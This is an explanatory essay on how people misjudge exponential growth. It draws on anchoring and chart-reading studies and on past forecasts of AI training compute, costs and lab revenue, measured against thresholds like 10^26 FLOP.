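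The participants' forecasts were wrong because the duckweed on the screen grew exponentially. Real duckweed runs out of open water, so its growth may follow an S-shaped curve, and on such a curve the proportional answer can be exactly right. For example, a logistic curve that rises from 1% to 99% of its ceiling passes 50% halfway through that period.

### Halfway to 10²⁶ FLOP

Training compute that starts at 10²⁵ FLOP and grows fivefold a year reaches a threshold of 10²⁶ in 17.2 months. It reaches half the threshold, 5 × 10²⁵, after 12 months. An analyst who assumes that half the time has also passed will expect to wait another 12 months, but the threshold is 5.2 months away.

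The error grows the longer the analyst has followed the trend. An analyst who started at 10²⁴ FLOP will have waited 29 months for compute to reach 5 × 10²⁵ and will expect to wait another 29, but the threshold is only 5.2 months away.

Half of the 17.2 months has passed when compute stands at 3.2 × 10²⁵, less than a third of the threshold. In general, with x for the starting level and T for the threshold, the quantity at half time is

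√(x × T)

This is the geometric mean of the two, which is as many doublings above x as it is below T.

After 8.6 months, compute has risen by 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and has another 6.8 × 10²⁵ to go. An official who expects it to keep rising by the same amount each month could easily estimate that the rest will take 27 months. The official might then conclude that growth is behind schedule and push the expected date back, although compute is exactly on trend and will reach the threshold in another 8.6 months.

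It is safer to ignore the time that has passed and count the doublings that remain.

| Share of the threshold reached | Doublings left | Time left at fivefold growth a year | Time left if last year's increase just repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 34.3 months | 124 years |
| 5% | 4.3 | 22.3 months | 24 years |
| 10% | 3.3 | 17.2 months | 11 years |
| 25% | 2.0 | 10.3 months | 45 months |
| 50% | 1.0 | 5.2 months | 15 months |
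| 75% | 0.4 | 2.1 months | 5 months |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.8 months | 1.7 months |

The last column is for someone who assumes the quantity will grow every year by the same amount as it did over the past year. That forecast is off by about a month at 90% of the threshold and by more than a century at 1%.

### Dismissing 1% as barely begun

On day 41 the lily pads cover less than 1% of the lake, but only seven of the 48 days are left. Thinking that a process has hardly started at 1% of a threshold is a natural mistake, and it is the same one as the halfway-point error, because it treats the share of the quantity as the share of the time. On the 10-centimetre pond, 1% is one square centimetre of duckweed.

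Training GPT-3 took about 0.3% of 10²⁶ FLOP, and training GPT-4, less than three years later, took about 20%. Four-fifths of the distance to 10²⁶ remained when measured in FLOP, but 6.1 of the 8.4 doublings between GPT-3 and 10²⁶ had already happened.

A trend at 1% of a threshold does have more time to slow down before reaching it than a trend at 50%. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the wait from 1% would be 60 months instead of 34, while the wait from 50% would be nine months instead of five. So someone at 1% can reasonably argue that the threshold is far off because the trend might not last, but not just because the percentage is small.

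### When "halfway" has no clear meaning

The lily-pad question gives a start date and an end date, so "half the time" has a definite meaning. Most real trends have no natural starting point. If the count starts with a model of 10²⁵ FLOP, the halfway point in time to 10²⁶ is 3.2 × 10²⁵, but if it starts at 10²³, the halfway point is 3.2 × 10²⁴. Neither starting point is wrong, and the choice doesn't affect when compute will reach 10²⁶. "One doubling left" doesn't depend on a starting point, so it better describes where a trend stands.

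If the growth rate is constant, an exponential reaches half time at the geometric mean of its starting value and the threshold, so uncertainty about the rate affects only the date. If the rate changes, the halfway value changes too. Suppose that compute grows fivefold a year from 10²⁵ to 3.2 × 10²⁵ and 2.5-fold a year after that. The whole rise to 10²⁶ takes about 24 months, and half of that time has passed when compute reaches about 4 × 10²⁵. An analyst can't locate that point without first forecasting the slowdown.

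An S-shaped curve can make a halfway reading wrong in the other direction. Suppose a quantity initially grows fivefold a year and has a threshold at 99% of its ceiling. When it reaches half the ceiling, a forecaster who assumes exponential growth will expect it to cross the threshold in about five months. It will actually take 34 months, so the forecast is more than two years too early.

The present level may also be too uncertain for "half" to mean much. Even if Epoch AI labels an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP "Confident", the true figure could be 1.7 × 10²⁵ or 1.5 × 10²⁶. At the illustrative rate, compute could be more than 13 months short of the threshold or three months past it.

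Finally, each developer's compute rises in steps from one model to the next. If a developer trains one large model a year and each uses five times as much compute as the last, a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is followed by one with 1.5 × 10²⁶, and no model falls between half the threshold and the threshold itself. If the steps fall at random relative to the threshold, this happens in about 57% of cases, and an observer waiting for a model to reach the halfway point will see the next one cross the threshold first.

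## Anchoring on familiar numbers

Even someone who counts doublings correctly needs a starting figure, and usually takes whatever is at hand, such as last year's revenue or the last training compute figure a developer published. People tend to adjust too little from such a number. *Judgment under Uncertainty*, a 1974 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, named this tendency anchoring.

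In a demonstration published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The group that got 10 gave a median estimate of 25%, and the group that got 65 gave 45%. Paying participants for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

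### A multiplication problem

Another of their experiments is closer to the problem of judging growth. Two groups of high school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 1×2×3×4×5×6×7×8 and the other saw 8×7×6×5×4×3×2×1. The median guess was 512 in the first group and 2,250 in the second. The correct answer is 40,320.

Tversky and Kahneman thought the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated from there. After four numbers, someone working up from 1 has reached 24 and someone working down from 8 has reached 1,680. Both then extrapolate too little, but the second person does so from a larger number.

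Bye, Marupudi and colleagues repeated the task with 140 people (*Calibration information reduces bias during estimation of factorials*). Most again guessed far too low, but the group that saw the descending order didn't guess significantly higher than the other group. So the evidence that people underestimate the product is stronger than the evidence that the first few steps determine the size of the error. The medians in the original study differ by a factor of 4.4, but they are too low by factors of 79 and 18, so most of the error would remain even if everyone started from the 8.

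### How well anchoring holds up

Anchoring is one of the more reliable findings in psychology, at least when the number is relevant to the question. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), tested four anchoring questions in 36 samples, with more than 5,000 people answering each. When asked for the population of Chicago, people given a low anchor of 200,000 answered about 1 million on average, while those given a high anchor of 5 million answered about 3 million. All four questions produced a significant effect in every sample. The effects were also larger than in the original study, though the comparison isn't quite fair because the original researchers calculated theirs from a different design.

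In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, the average anchoring effect was 0.83 standard deviations, and it stayed large after a correction for publication bias. The effect was weaker, or absent, when the number was random or when people saw it only incidentally. In the five experiments in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?*, a number shown on its own also had no effect on later estimates. *Conducting Online Behavioral Research Using Crowdsourcing Services in Japan* used participants' own phone numbers as anchors for the number of African countries, and found a weak effect in students and none in online workers. Some of the workers may have looked up the answer, as 9% gave exactly the figure that a web search would have found.

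The wheel-of-fortune experiment is a poor model of how forecasters anchor, because their anchors are mostly real figures about the quantity they are forecasting. Starting from the latest known value is sensible. Forecasters go wrong when they adjust too little from that value or don't notice that it is old.

Researchers still disagree about why people stay close to the anchor. Epley and Gilovich developed Tversky and Kahneman's idea by proposing that people check whether a number is plausible, move a step if it isn't, and stop at the first plausible value. Plausible values form a range around the truth, so people stop at the edge nearest the anchor. In a rival account, considering the anchor brings to mind facts that fit it. For example, someone who has just considered whether Chicago has 5 million people will think of things that are true of very large cities.

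Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) write in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* that other researchers have already falsified that rival account. They then tested whether people move away from the anchor step by step, in which case those with less time should end up closer to it. In four experiments with 898 people, time pressure made no difference. The test was imperfect, because anchoring disappeared in the two experiments that didn't ask people to type in a number, and in a third, people with a time limit reported feeling no more hurried than the rest. Röseler and colleagues still favour some form of adjustment, but one in which people can move back towards the anchor as well as away from it. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, offers some support for adjustment, since anchoring was stronger when people had something else to keep in mind.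 Anchoring was weaker among people who felt they knew more about the subject.

For a forecaster, the dispute mainly affects how to reduce anchoring. There isn't good evidence that thinking for longer helps. Paying people for accuracy reduced anchoring somewhat in the meta-analysis but little or not at all in the metastudy. Finding a better starting number is probably more useful.

### What an old figure costs

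Staying too close to today's value causes only a small error when a quantity grows slowly, but when it grows fivefold a year, the forecast falls further behind every year. Suppose that training compute stands at 10²⁵ FLOP and rose by 8 × 10²⁴ over the past year. A forecaster who adds 8 × 10²⁴ for each year ahead will underestimate compute by a factor of 2.8 after one year, 9.6 after two and 37 after three, because the true increase gets five times larger every year.

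The starting value can also be out of date. If a figure is S months old and the quantity doubles every d months, the present value is higher by a factor of

2^(S/d)

| Age of the figure | Growth of 3% a year | 2.5-fold growth a year | Fivefold growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.01 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 1.01 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 1.03 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 24 months | 1.06 | 6.3 | 25 |

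People can get a rough idea of an economy's size from an official figure without checking which month it was measured, but a training compute figure is close to useless without a date.

When a quantity doubles every d months, a figure that is S months old is too low by a factor of 2^(S/d). Treating that figure as current adds exactly S months to the estimated time before the quantity crosses a threshold. A forecaster who mistakes a year-old figure for a current one will expect the crossing a year too late, however fast the quantity is growing. Counting from the figure's actual date avoids this error.

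### The AI Digest revenue question

An AI Digest survey shows how much an old figure can influence forecasts. From November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, the publication asked people to forecast the combined annualized revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, 317 people answered, and their median forecast was $16 billion. The actual figure was $30.4 billion.

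The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, a post by the organisers, breaks this down into $3.6 billion for OpenAI, about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. OpenAI's figure dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the company's annualized revenue was about $5.5 billion. Epoch AI puts the true total at $6.4 billion.

The median forecast implies 3.4-fold growth from the figure in the survey. Revenue actually grew 4.75-fold from the true start. The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.90, which splits into two parts:

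30.4/16 = (6.4/4.7) × (4.75/3.4)

The old baseline accounts for a factor of 1.36 and faster growth than forecast for a factor of 1.40, which are 48% and 52% of the miss on a logarithmic scale.

The split has to be in factors, because a split in dollars depends on which error the analyst corrects first. Correcting the baseline first raises the forecast from $16 billion to $21.8 billion, so the baseline seems to explain $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion shortfall. If the analyst corrects the growth rate first, the baseline explains $8.1 billion.

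All this assumes that respondents multiplied the figure they saw, as Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, did. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she forecast about $17 billion and at first thought she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue. She then realised that she must have multiplied the baseline by a growth factor, and she now suspects that the baseline was too low. According to Epoch AI, many of the respondents who explained their forecasts also extrapolated, mostly at twofold to threefold a year. That is less than the 3.4-fold growth in the median forecast, so some people probably started from another figure, possibly OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025, which the organisers also list.

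The part of the error that came from the baseline was avoidable. OpenAI's annualized revenue grew 2.25-fold in eight months, from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024. At that rate it would grow 1.5-fold in the next four months, to $5.4 billion, and the actual figure was about $5.5 billion. The longer trend was a better guide than the period from June to August, when revenue barely moved.

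The growth half of the miss was much harder to foresee. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Respondents who forecast 3.4-fold growth for 2025 already expected slightly more than the 2024 rate, so exponential growth bias doesn't explain this part of the miss. Growth sped up, while most people reasonably expect it to slow as a company gets bigger.

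Other forecasters did only slightly better. In February 2025, nine people answered the same question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2025). Their median forecast was $18.2 billion, and the top of their middle range was $26.2 billion.

Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. They could add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did, compared with 70% to 87% for the survey's other questions of this kind. Tversky and Kahneman explained narrow ranges by proposing that people start from their best estimate and don't move far enough in either direction. This can't fully explain the result, since the same respondents' ranges for most of the AI benchmarks were about right. The benchmarks mostly had a maximum score, while revenue could keep multiplying. Someone who thinks "$16 billion, give or take half" stops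 at $24 billion, while someone who thinks "within a factor of two" goes up to $32 billion and includes the outcome.

Forecasts made from an old baseline aren't always too low. The survey also gave out-of-date scores for two benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, it listed the best score as 35%, although a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast was 62% and the outcome was 82%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering tasks, some respondents started from 55% although the record was already higher, yet the median forecast of 88% was above the eventual 81%. Scores on these benchmarks can't exceed 100%, and the forecasters expected them to rise quickly towards that limit.

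The revenue figures that replaced the 2024 ones have gone out of date even faster. You and Bye put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August, so anyone still quoting the January figure in August was off by a factor of 3.5. Cotra's median forecast for December 2026, which also included xAI, was $110 billion. She described this as roughly a fivefold increase on $30.5 billion, but it is only 3.6-fold. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had nearly reached her forecast by August.

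Some forecasters in a later tournament started from what AI projects cost at the time, which is the same habit with a different number.

### Round numbers and powers of ten

Familiar numbers can also distort a forecast by changing how people see the threshold. A power of ten like 10²⁶ looks like a boundary, so a value just below it feels very different from one just above it.

Direct evidence that forecasters treat round numbers this way is thin. In the AI Digest survey, the median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and the outcome was about 0.6%. Epoch AI's analyst guessed that people had picked round numbers like 1% or 2% without much thought. Psychologists have also studied whether round numbers are weaker anchors because people adjust less from precise ones. Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No.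 111)* (2018) describes an article with six studies of this idea. The later *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* found that precision had little or no effect. So 10²⁶ probably isn't a special kind of anchor, though people see it much more often than they see 9.7 × 10²⁵.

At fivefold growth a year, going from 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.1 × 10²⁶ takes about a month and a half, though the two figures are on opposite sides of the 10²⁶ line. Going from 10²⁵ to 9 × 10²⁵ takes more than 16 months, yet both are "below 10²⁶". When Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models had used less than 10²⁶, his description would apply equally to a model just under the line and to one 16 months of growth behind it.

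The line also seems natural only because of the units used. Expressed as the time one H100 chip would need to do the same computation, it is about 3,170 years, which nobody would consider a natural boundary.

Lawmakers have made 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ legal thresholds for some purposes, so a company's lawyers are right to care which side a model falls on. But 9 × 10²⁵ and 1.1 × 10²⁶ are practically the same for judging what the model can do, and outsiders' estimates are usually too rough to tell them apart.

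People also introduce error when they shorten a figure to its power of ten. Someone who calls every model between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP "a 10²⁵ model" ignores up to 17 months of growth, and about 8.6 months on average if the models are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Rounding to the nearest power of ten halves the average error to 4.3 months, and keeping one more digit nearly eliminates it.

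## How charts and wording change the judgement

Growth of 14% a month, fivefold growth a year and a doubling time of 5.2 months all describe the same trend, but people will probably forecast differently depending on which description they hear. There are few experiments on this, and most date from the coronavirus pandemic. In *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022) searched for studies of how people misjudge the growth of epidemics. By February 2022 they had found about a dozen, which were too varied to combine in a meta-analysis.

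### Doubling times and dates

In late March 2020, when Swiss schools and most shops were closed, Schonger and Sele asked 459 students about a country with 974 cases of a disease (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). Without countermeasures, cases would grow 26% a day and reach about a million in 30 days. Hand-washing and social distancing would cut the growth to 9% a day. About half of the students saw these growth rates, and the rest saw the equivalent doubling times of 3 days and 8 days. Some estimated how many cases there would be in 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. Schonger and Sele asked them not to use calculators.

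The table gives the median answers. The percentage after each is the share of students who erred in the direction of exponential growth bias, meaning they estimated too few cases, too long a wait or too small a benefit.

| Question | Right answer | Students told the growth rate | Students told the doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | about 13,000 | 5,000 (65%) | 15,000 (41%) |
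| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 (90%) | 256,000 (67%) |
| Days until 1 million cases, slow growth | 80 | 90 (54%) | 80 (28%) |
| Days until 1 million cases, fast growth | 30 | 30 (42%) | 30 (21%) |
| Cases avoided in 30 days by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 (94%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| Days gained by slowing growth | 50 | 60 (44%) | 50 (36%) |

Knowing the doubling time helped, but not enough when growth was fast. The median student who knew that cases doubled every three days still expected only a quarter of the true number.

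Asking for a date helped more, partly because of arithmetic. Someone who perceives 26% growth as 15% will underestimate the cases on day 30 by a factor of about 15, but will expect the millionth case on day 50 instead of day 30. But that person would count as biased on either question, so the arithmetic can't explain why the share of biased students fell from 90% to 42%.

The 30-day result is a little suspect, since a student with no idea might well guess a month. The slow-growth version is a better test. Students who knew the growth rate typically gave a date ten days too late, while the median student who knew the doubling time was exactly right. A million cases is almost exactly ten doublings from 974, so the students who knew the doubling time only had to multiply ten by eight days. Real thresholds are seldom a whole number of doublings away, but a tenfold increase is always a little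 over three doublings.

The students did worst at estimating how many cases the measures would avoid. Most of those who answered this question first gave a number smaller than the difference between their own forecasts with and without the measures. People therefore seem to underestimate the effect of slowing growth even more than they underestimate growth. Suppose a rule slowed growth in training compute from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, starting from 10²⁵ FLOP. A legislator could hear that compute after 17 months would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶, or that the rule would delay reaching 10²⁶ by 13 months. Both are true, but people are more likely to judge the delay correctly.

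Knowing about the bias didn't keep the students from showing it. Schonger and Sele report that, among those who forecast case numbers, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought most other participants had guessed too low. The question was about other people, so some students may have thought they were exceptions.

Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives a rough doubling time, so something growing 9% a day doubles in about 8 days. *Underestimation of money growth and pensions* (McGowan, Lunn and Robertson, 2019) cites earlier research which found that experts often used this rule, and that teaching it to other people led to more correct answers about savings. The rule becomes inaccurate when growth per period is large. For growth of 400% a year it gives about two months instead of 5.2, but for the equivalent 14.4% a month it gives five months.

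### Estimating in short steps

Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans in March 2020 to guess the country's total coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 46%. Conservatives underestimated growth more than liberals. People can therefore misjudge exponential growth even in recent, widely reported figures, not only when predicting the future.

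In a second study, Lammers and colleagues warned some participants that many people wrongly imagine a constant daily increase, and told them that cases were doubling every three days. These participants' guesses curved upwards more than the control group's, and they supported social distancing more strongly.

In the third study, participants learned the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, then estimated the number 15 days later. One group worked in five steps, writing down a figure for every third day. Its final estimates were 2.7 times as high as those of people who answered all at once. This group also gave more support to social distancing and a lockdown, and a statistical analysis linked the extra support to the higher estimates.

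Estimating every year in between didn't help at all in the 1975 pollution experiment. Lammers and colleagues suggest that estimating in steps helped with the virus because it mattered to people personally and was constantly in the news. A simpler explanation is that their participants already knew the doubling time and each step was exactly one doubling, while people who saw the pollution index had to work out the growth factor themselves. If so, steps of another length, or steps without a known doubling time, will help much less.

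Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, repeated the third study with 124 German students in November 2020. Students who worked in steps gave estimates 142% higher than the control group. These students had more help than the Americans because they were told to double the number every three days. The control group had to infer this from two case counts. The researchers also re-examined the American data and suspected that 10–15% of the participants had answered carelessly, with absurdly high figures from the first step. Such answers raise the average and make a remedy for underestimation look more effective than it is. The German result is therefore more trustworthy, though the sample was small.

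The German students who had worked in steps approved of contact restrictions more than the control group did. The two groups approved about equally of closing restaurants and of compulsory masks, and the difference for part-remote schooling was not significant. A better forecast may change people's views on some measures but not others.

Counting in doubling steps also assumes that the stated doubling time will stay the same. Five doublings from 50,000 cases give 1.6 million, but a person who calculates this correctly will still be wrong if the epidemic slows in the second week.

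Practice helps less. McGowan and colleagues let people practise with a pension calculator that illustrated the cost of starting late. This only partly reduced their underestimation, and mainly among better-educated people who had no pension. In another of their experiments, 39 people at an economics and psychology conference, nearly all academic researchers, had 30 seconds to estimate what €1,000 would grow to in 30 years at 5%. The median answer was €4,500, close to the correct €4,322. But the middle half of the answers ranged from about 0.6 to 3.9 times the correct amount, so even people who knew about compounding could overestimate several-fold.

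Feedback made people very accurate in the laboratory, but mainly over short horizons. A hospital manager who forecasts tomorrow's admissions can check the forecast against the outcome every day, while someone who forecasts next year's largest training run can do so only once a year.

### What people see on a logarithmic axis

Printing the increases helps people forecast, while adding more data points doesn't. A table that gives one training-compute figure a year, with the yearly increase beside it, should therefore be more useful to a reader than a table of every known model.

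The choice of axis has a larger effect, at least on how well people understand a chart. Researchers usually draw AI trends on a logarithmic scale because the values span many orders of magnitude. On a linear axis that runs up to 10²⁷ FLOP, GPT-4 is at 2% of the height and GPT-3 is indistinguishable from zero. On a logarithmic axis, the slope of the straight line gives the growth rate. *Logarithmic vs Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support* describes a chart from which anyone could see that confirmed coronavirus cases had grown tenfold in just over a week in March 2020.

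Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and straight lines are easy to extend, so a logarithmic axis ought to reduce exponential growth bias. Ciccione and colleagues found that it did. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of five invented epidemics and asked for the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers saw each epidemic on linear and logarithmic axes, with the top of the axis at 1,000 or 10,000 cases. On the linear axis that went up to 10,000, all 20 days fell in the bottom tenth of the chart.

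With logarithmic axes, the volunteers' estimates were close to the truth for the slowest epidemic, which grew about 31% a day, and the height of the axis made no difference. With linear axes, their estimates were lower for the two slowest epidemics. For most of the faster ones, they did worst with the tall linear axis and about equally well with the other three charts. A chart of training compute often needs a tall axis, for example to include a threshold ten or a hundred times above today's models, and a linear axis is most misleading when it is tall.

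But Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to the volunteers beforehand. Readers who have to work out the scale themselves make many mistakes. In *Is my visualization better than yours?*, Melnik-Leroy, Aidokas and colleagues (2023) gave 95 Lithuanian students a chart of daily cases in three countries and asked the same questions about a linear and a logarithmic version.

| Task | Correct with a linear axis | Correct with a logarithmic axis |
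|---|---|---|
| Read off the number of cases on one day | 86% | 42% |
| Say in which of two periods cases rose more | 95% | 42% |
| Say how the gap between two countries changed | 93% | 54% |
| Say which country's path a third would follow | 60% | 96% |

The value in the first task lay halfway between the gridlines for 100 and 1,000, which is about 300, but many students said 500. Someone who makes this mistake halfway between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP will read 5 × 10²⁵ instead of 3.2 × 10²⁵, and will expect compute to reach the threshold in 5.2 months instead of 8.6. The error comes from converting the height into a number, since halfway up on a logarithmic axis is also halfway in time.

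The last task in the table only requires comparing slopes, and the logarithmic axis was much better for it. When students had to forecast a number, they guessed too low with the linear axis and too high with the logarithmic one.

Scientists misread these axes too. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Duncan Menge and others in which professional ecologists interpreted graphs more accurately when the axes were linear. In *Behind the Paper*, an account of the study's origins, a team member recalls reviewing an otherwise excellent manuscript whose authors had misinterpreted their own central graph.

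### Does a logarithmic chart make growth look tame?

On a logarithmic axis, a rise from 100 to 1,000 epidemic cases looks the same size as a rise from 1,000 to 10,000, so an untrained reader could easily take exponential growth for steady, manageable growth. Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, tested this by showing about 2,000 Americans the country's coronavirus deaths up to 18 April 2020 on either a logarithmic or a linear axis.

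When asked which of two successive periods had the larger increase in deaths, 84% of the linear group and 41% of the logarithmic group answered correctly. For an invented disease, which participants couldn't have known about from the news, the study's regression implies about 92% and 10%. Guessing would produce more than 10% correct answers, so most of the logarithmic group must have thought the steeper part of the line meant more deaths. The logarithmic group was also about as confident in its answers as the linear group.

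The questions favoured the linear chart, which shows absolute increases directly. A reader raised this objection in a comment on *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020), suggesting that people shown a logarithmic chart might do better at judging whether transmission had slowed or at forecasting four weeks ahead. The reply conceded that this was possible.

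Both groups overestimated the following week's deaths, and the logarithmic chart made the error larger. The linear group expected 63,400 on average and the logarithmic group 71,300, but the actual figure was 54,300. By then deaths were doubling only about every 15 days. Romano and colleagues suspect that people anchored on the highest number on the axis, which was larger on the logarithmic chart.

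The logarithmic group was nevertheless less worried about the health crisis, perhaps because a flattening line looks like the end of an epidemic. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the paper suggests. Without adjustment, the difference in worry was only marginally significant (p = 0.08), and there was no detectable difference in support for closing businesses, wearing masks or paying a tax for masks. Differences on those questions appeared only when the analysis adjusted for other variables, including how well people understood the charts. The type of chart affected this understanding, and adjusting for a consequence of the treatment can produce differences that the treatment didn't cause.

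Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, asked 891 Americans to rate the COVID-19 epidemic in four countries. Those who saw logarithmic charts expected less growth than those who saw linear ones, judged the virus less dangerous, and saw less need for government measures and individual effort. The effects were small, with coefficients between 0.17 and 0.31 on seven-point scales, but they didn't depend on statistical adjustments.

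Their evidence on accuracy is weaker. People made larger errors with logarithmic charts, but the errors went in no consistent direction, and the tests Ryan and Evers had planned for their first two experiments found no significant difference. Most forecasts in those experiments were too low whichever axis people saw. The Canadian study with the tenfold-growth example, *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found that the axis made no difference to support for confinement. It seems that logarithmic charts often lead people to misread amounts and sometimes make them a little less alarmed.

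### Teaching people to read the scale

Explaining a logarithmic scale helps readers if the explanation is good enough. Romano and colleagues included a short explanation modelled on those in the *New York Times*, but most of the logarithmic group still got the question about deaths wrong. In an earlier version of Ryan and Evers's paper, *Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, education reduced the effects of a logarithmic axis but didn't eliminate them.

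Melnik-Leroy and colleagues showed students two slides explaining that each labelled line on a logarithmic chart was ten times the one below and that the marks in between were unevenly spaced. They also added labels and gridlines to the chart. The share of computer science students who read the number of cases correctly rose from 35% to 89%. Among language students it rose only from 50% to 58%, although they improved a good deal at identifying when cases had risen more. The two groups hadn't differed significantly before the slides.

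Nobody in this experiment answered the questions a second time without the slides, so the improvement could come from the explanation, the extra gridlines or a second attempt. All three are easy to provide. For example, someone who publishes a chart of training compute can label 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ as well as 10²⁵, which would at least stop people from reading the midpoint between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ as 5 × 10²⁵.

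Errors also look small on a logarithmic axis, and labels don't solve that problem. On a chart that spans five orders of magnitude, a threefold error in a model's compute moves its point by less than a tenth of the chart's height. At fivefold growth a year, the same error equals eight months of growth.

### Which display for which question

Someone who needs to know how soon a trend will reach a threshold should get a doubling time and a date, as in "Compute doubles about every five months, and at that rate it will reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 17 months." They can understand this without reading a chart axis or calculating compound growth. The sentence should include the rate because the date no longer holds if growth changes. Adding a second date for a slower rate, such as 30 months at 2.5-fold growth a year, is better still.

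A linear axis shows the scale of the consequences better. If a region has 1,000 hospital beds and 2,000 patients who need one, half the patients have no bed. A linear chart puts the patients at twice the height of the beds, while a logarithmic chart with gridlines at powers of ten puts them less than a third of a gridline interval above. The same applies to the money, chips or electricity that a trend will consume.

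Logarithmic axes suit readers who know how to use them and want to compare growth rates or see whether they are changing. They also suit anyone who has to show a distant threshold on the same chart as today's values. For the general public, Romano and colleagues recommend a linear chart by default, or at least showing both kinds together. They did not test the two side by side because they wanted to keep their groups large.

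## How forecasts of exponential trends have turned out

Professional forecasters of exponential trends have erred in both directions, even though their spreadsheets, logarithmic charts and time to think might be expected to keep them from the mistakes students make with duckweed and lily pads. Many of the dates they forecast for have now passed, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

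### The price of the largest training run

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months on questions about catastrophic risks. Eighty were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 were experts. One question asked how much the compute for the largest AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Rose Hadshar, who compared the answers with Epoch AI's estimates, reports that the median superforecaster expected $35 million for 2024 and the median expert expected $60 million.

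Both forecasts look too low. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Stanford University's AI Index estimated the compute for Google's Gemini Ultra, released that December, at about $190 million at cloud rental prices. That is more than five times the superforecasters' figure and three times the experts', a year before the date they were forecasting for. Estimates that count only the wear on chips a company already owns are much lower, and by that measure the experts may have been close.

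OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, two months before the forecasts closed, but didn't announce it until the following March. The forecasters were therefore working from an old starting figure, as people did with the AI Digest revenue question two years later. One team wrote that training cost "seems to have been stuck in the $10M figure", and another noted that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million. Going from $10 million to $35 million by the end of 2024 takes growth of almost 80% a year, so the forecasters did expect fast growth. Much of their error came from not knowing the current cost, which OpenAI was keeping secret, and that part is hard to attribute to exponential growth bias.

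The longer-range forecasts are harder to excuse. The table compares the growth that they imply with the range that Epoch AI used in 2023.

| Source of the range | Growth in spending a year | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 6–11% | 7–11 years | 22–37 years |
| Experts | 6–20% | 4–13 years | 13–42 years |
| Epoch AI | 34–91% | 1.1–2.4 years | 3.5–8 years |

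The tournament's growth rates come from the low and high ends of the forecasts for 2024 and 2050, so they are averages over 26 years, and growth had to slow at some point in that time. Spending that started at $60 million and grew 91% a year would pass $1,000 trillion by 2050, several times what the world economy produces in a year. But the superforecasters' 11% would take $35 million to only about $530 million by 2050, which OpenAI and Anthropic together took in every two days at their August 2026 revenue.

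The forecasters had reasons to expect a slowdown. Some thought developers would run short of training text, and one team concluded that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla", a model DeepMind had published that spring. OpenAI used more than 30 times as much compute for GPT-4 as DeepMind had for Chinchilla. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or suspected that researchers had been showing off and that companies would soon be more sensible. People with higher forecasts mostly cited competition between rich companies. The argument about data was wrong, although it was specific to AI and reasons of that kind can justify damping a trend.

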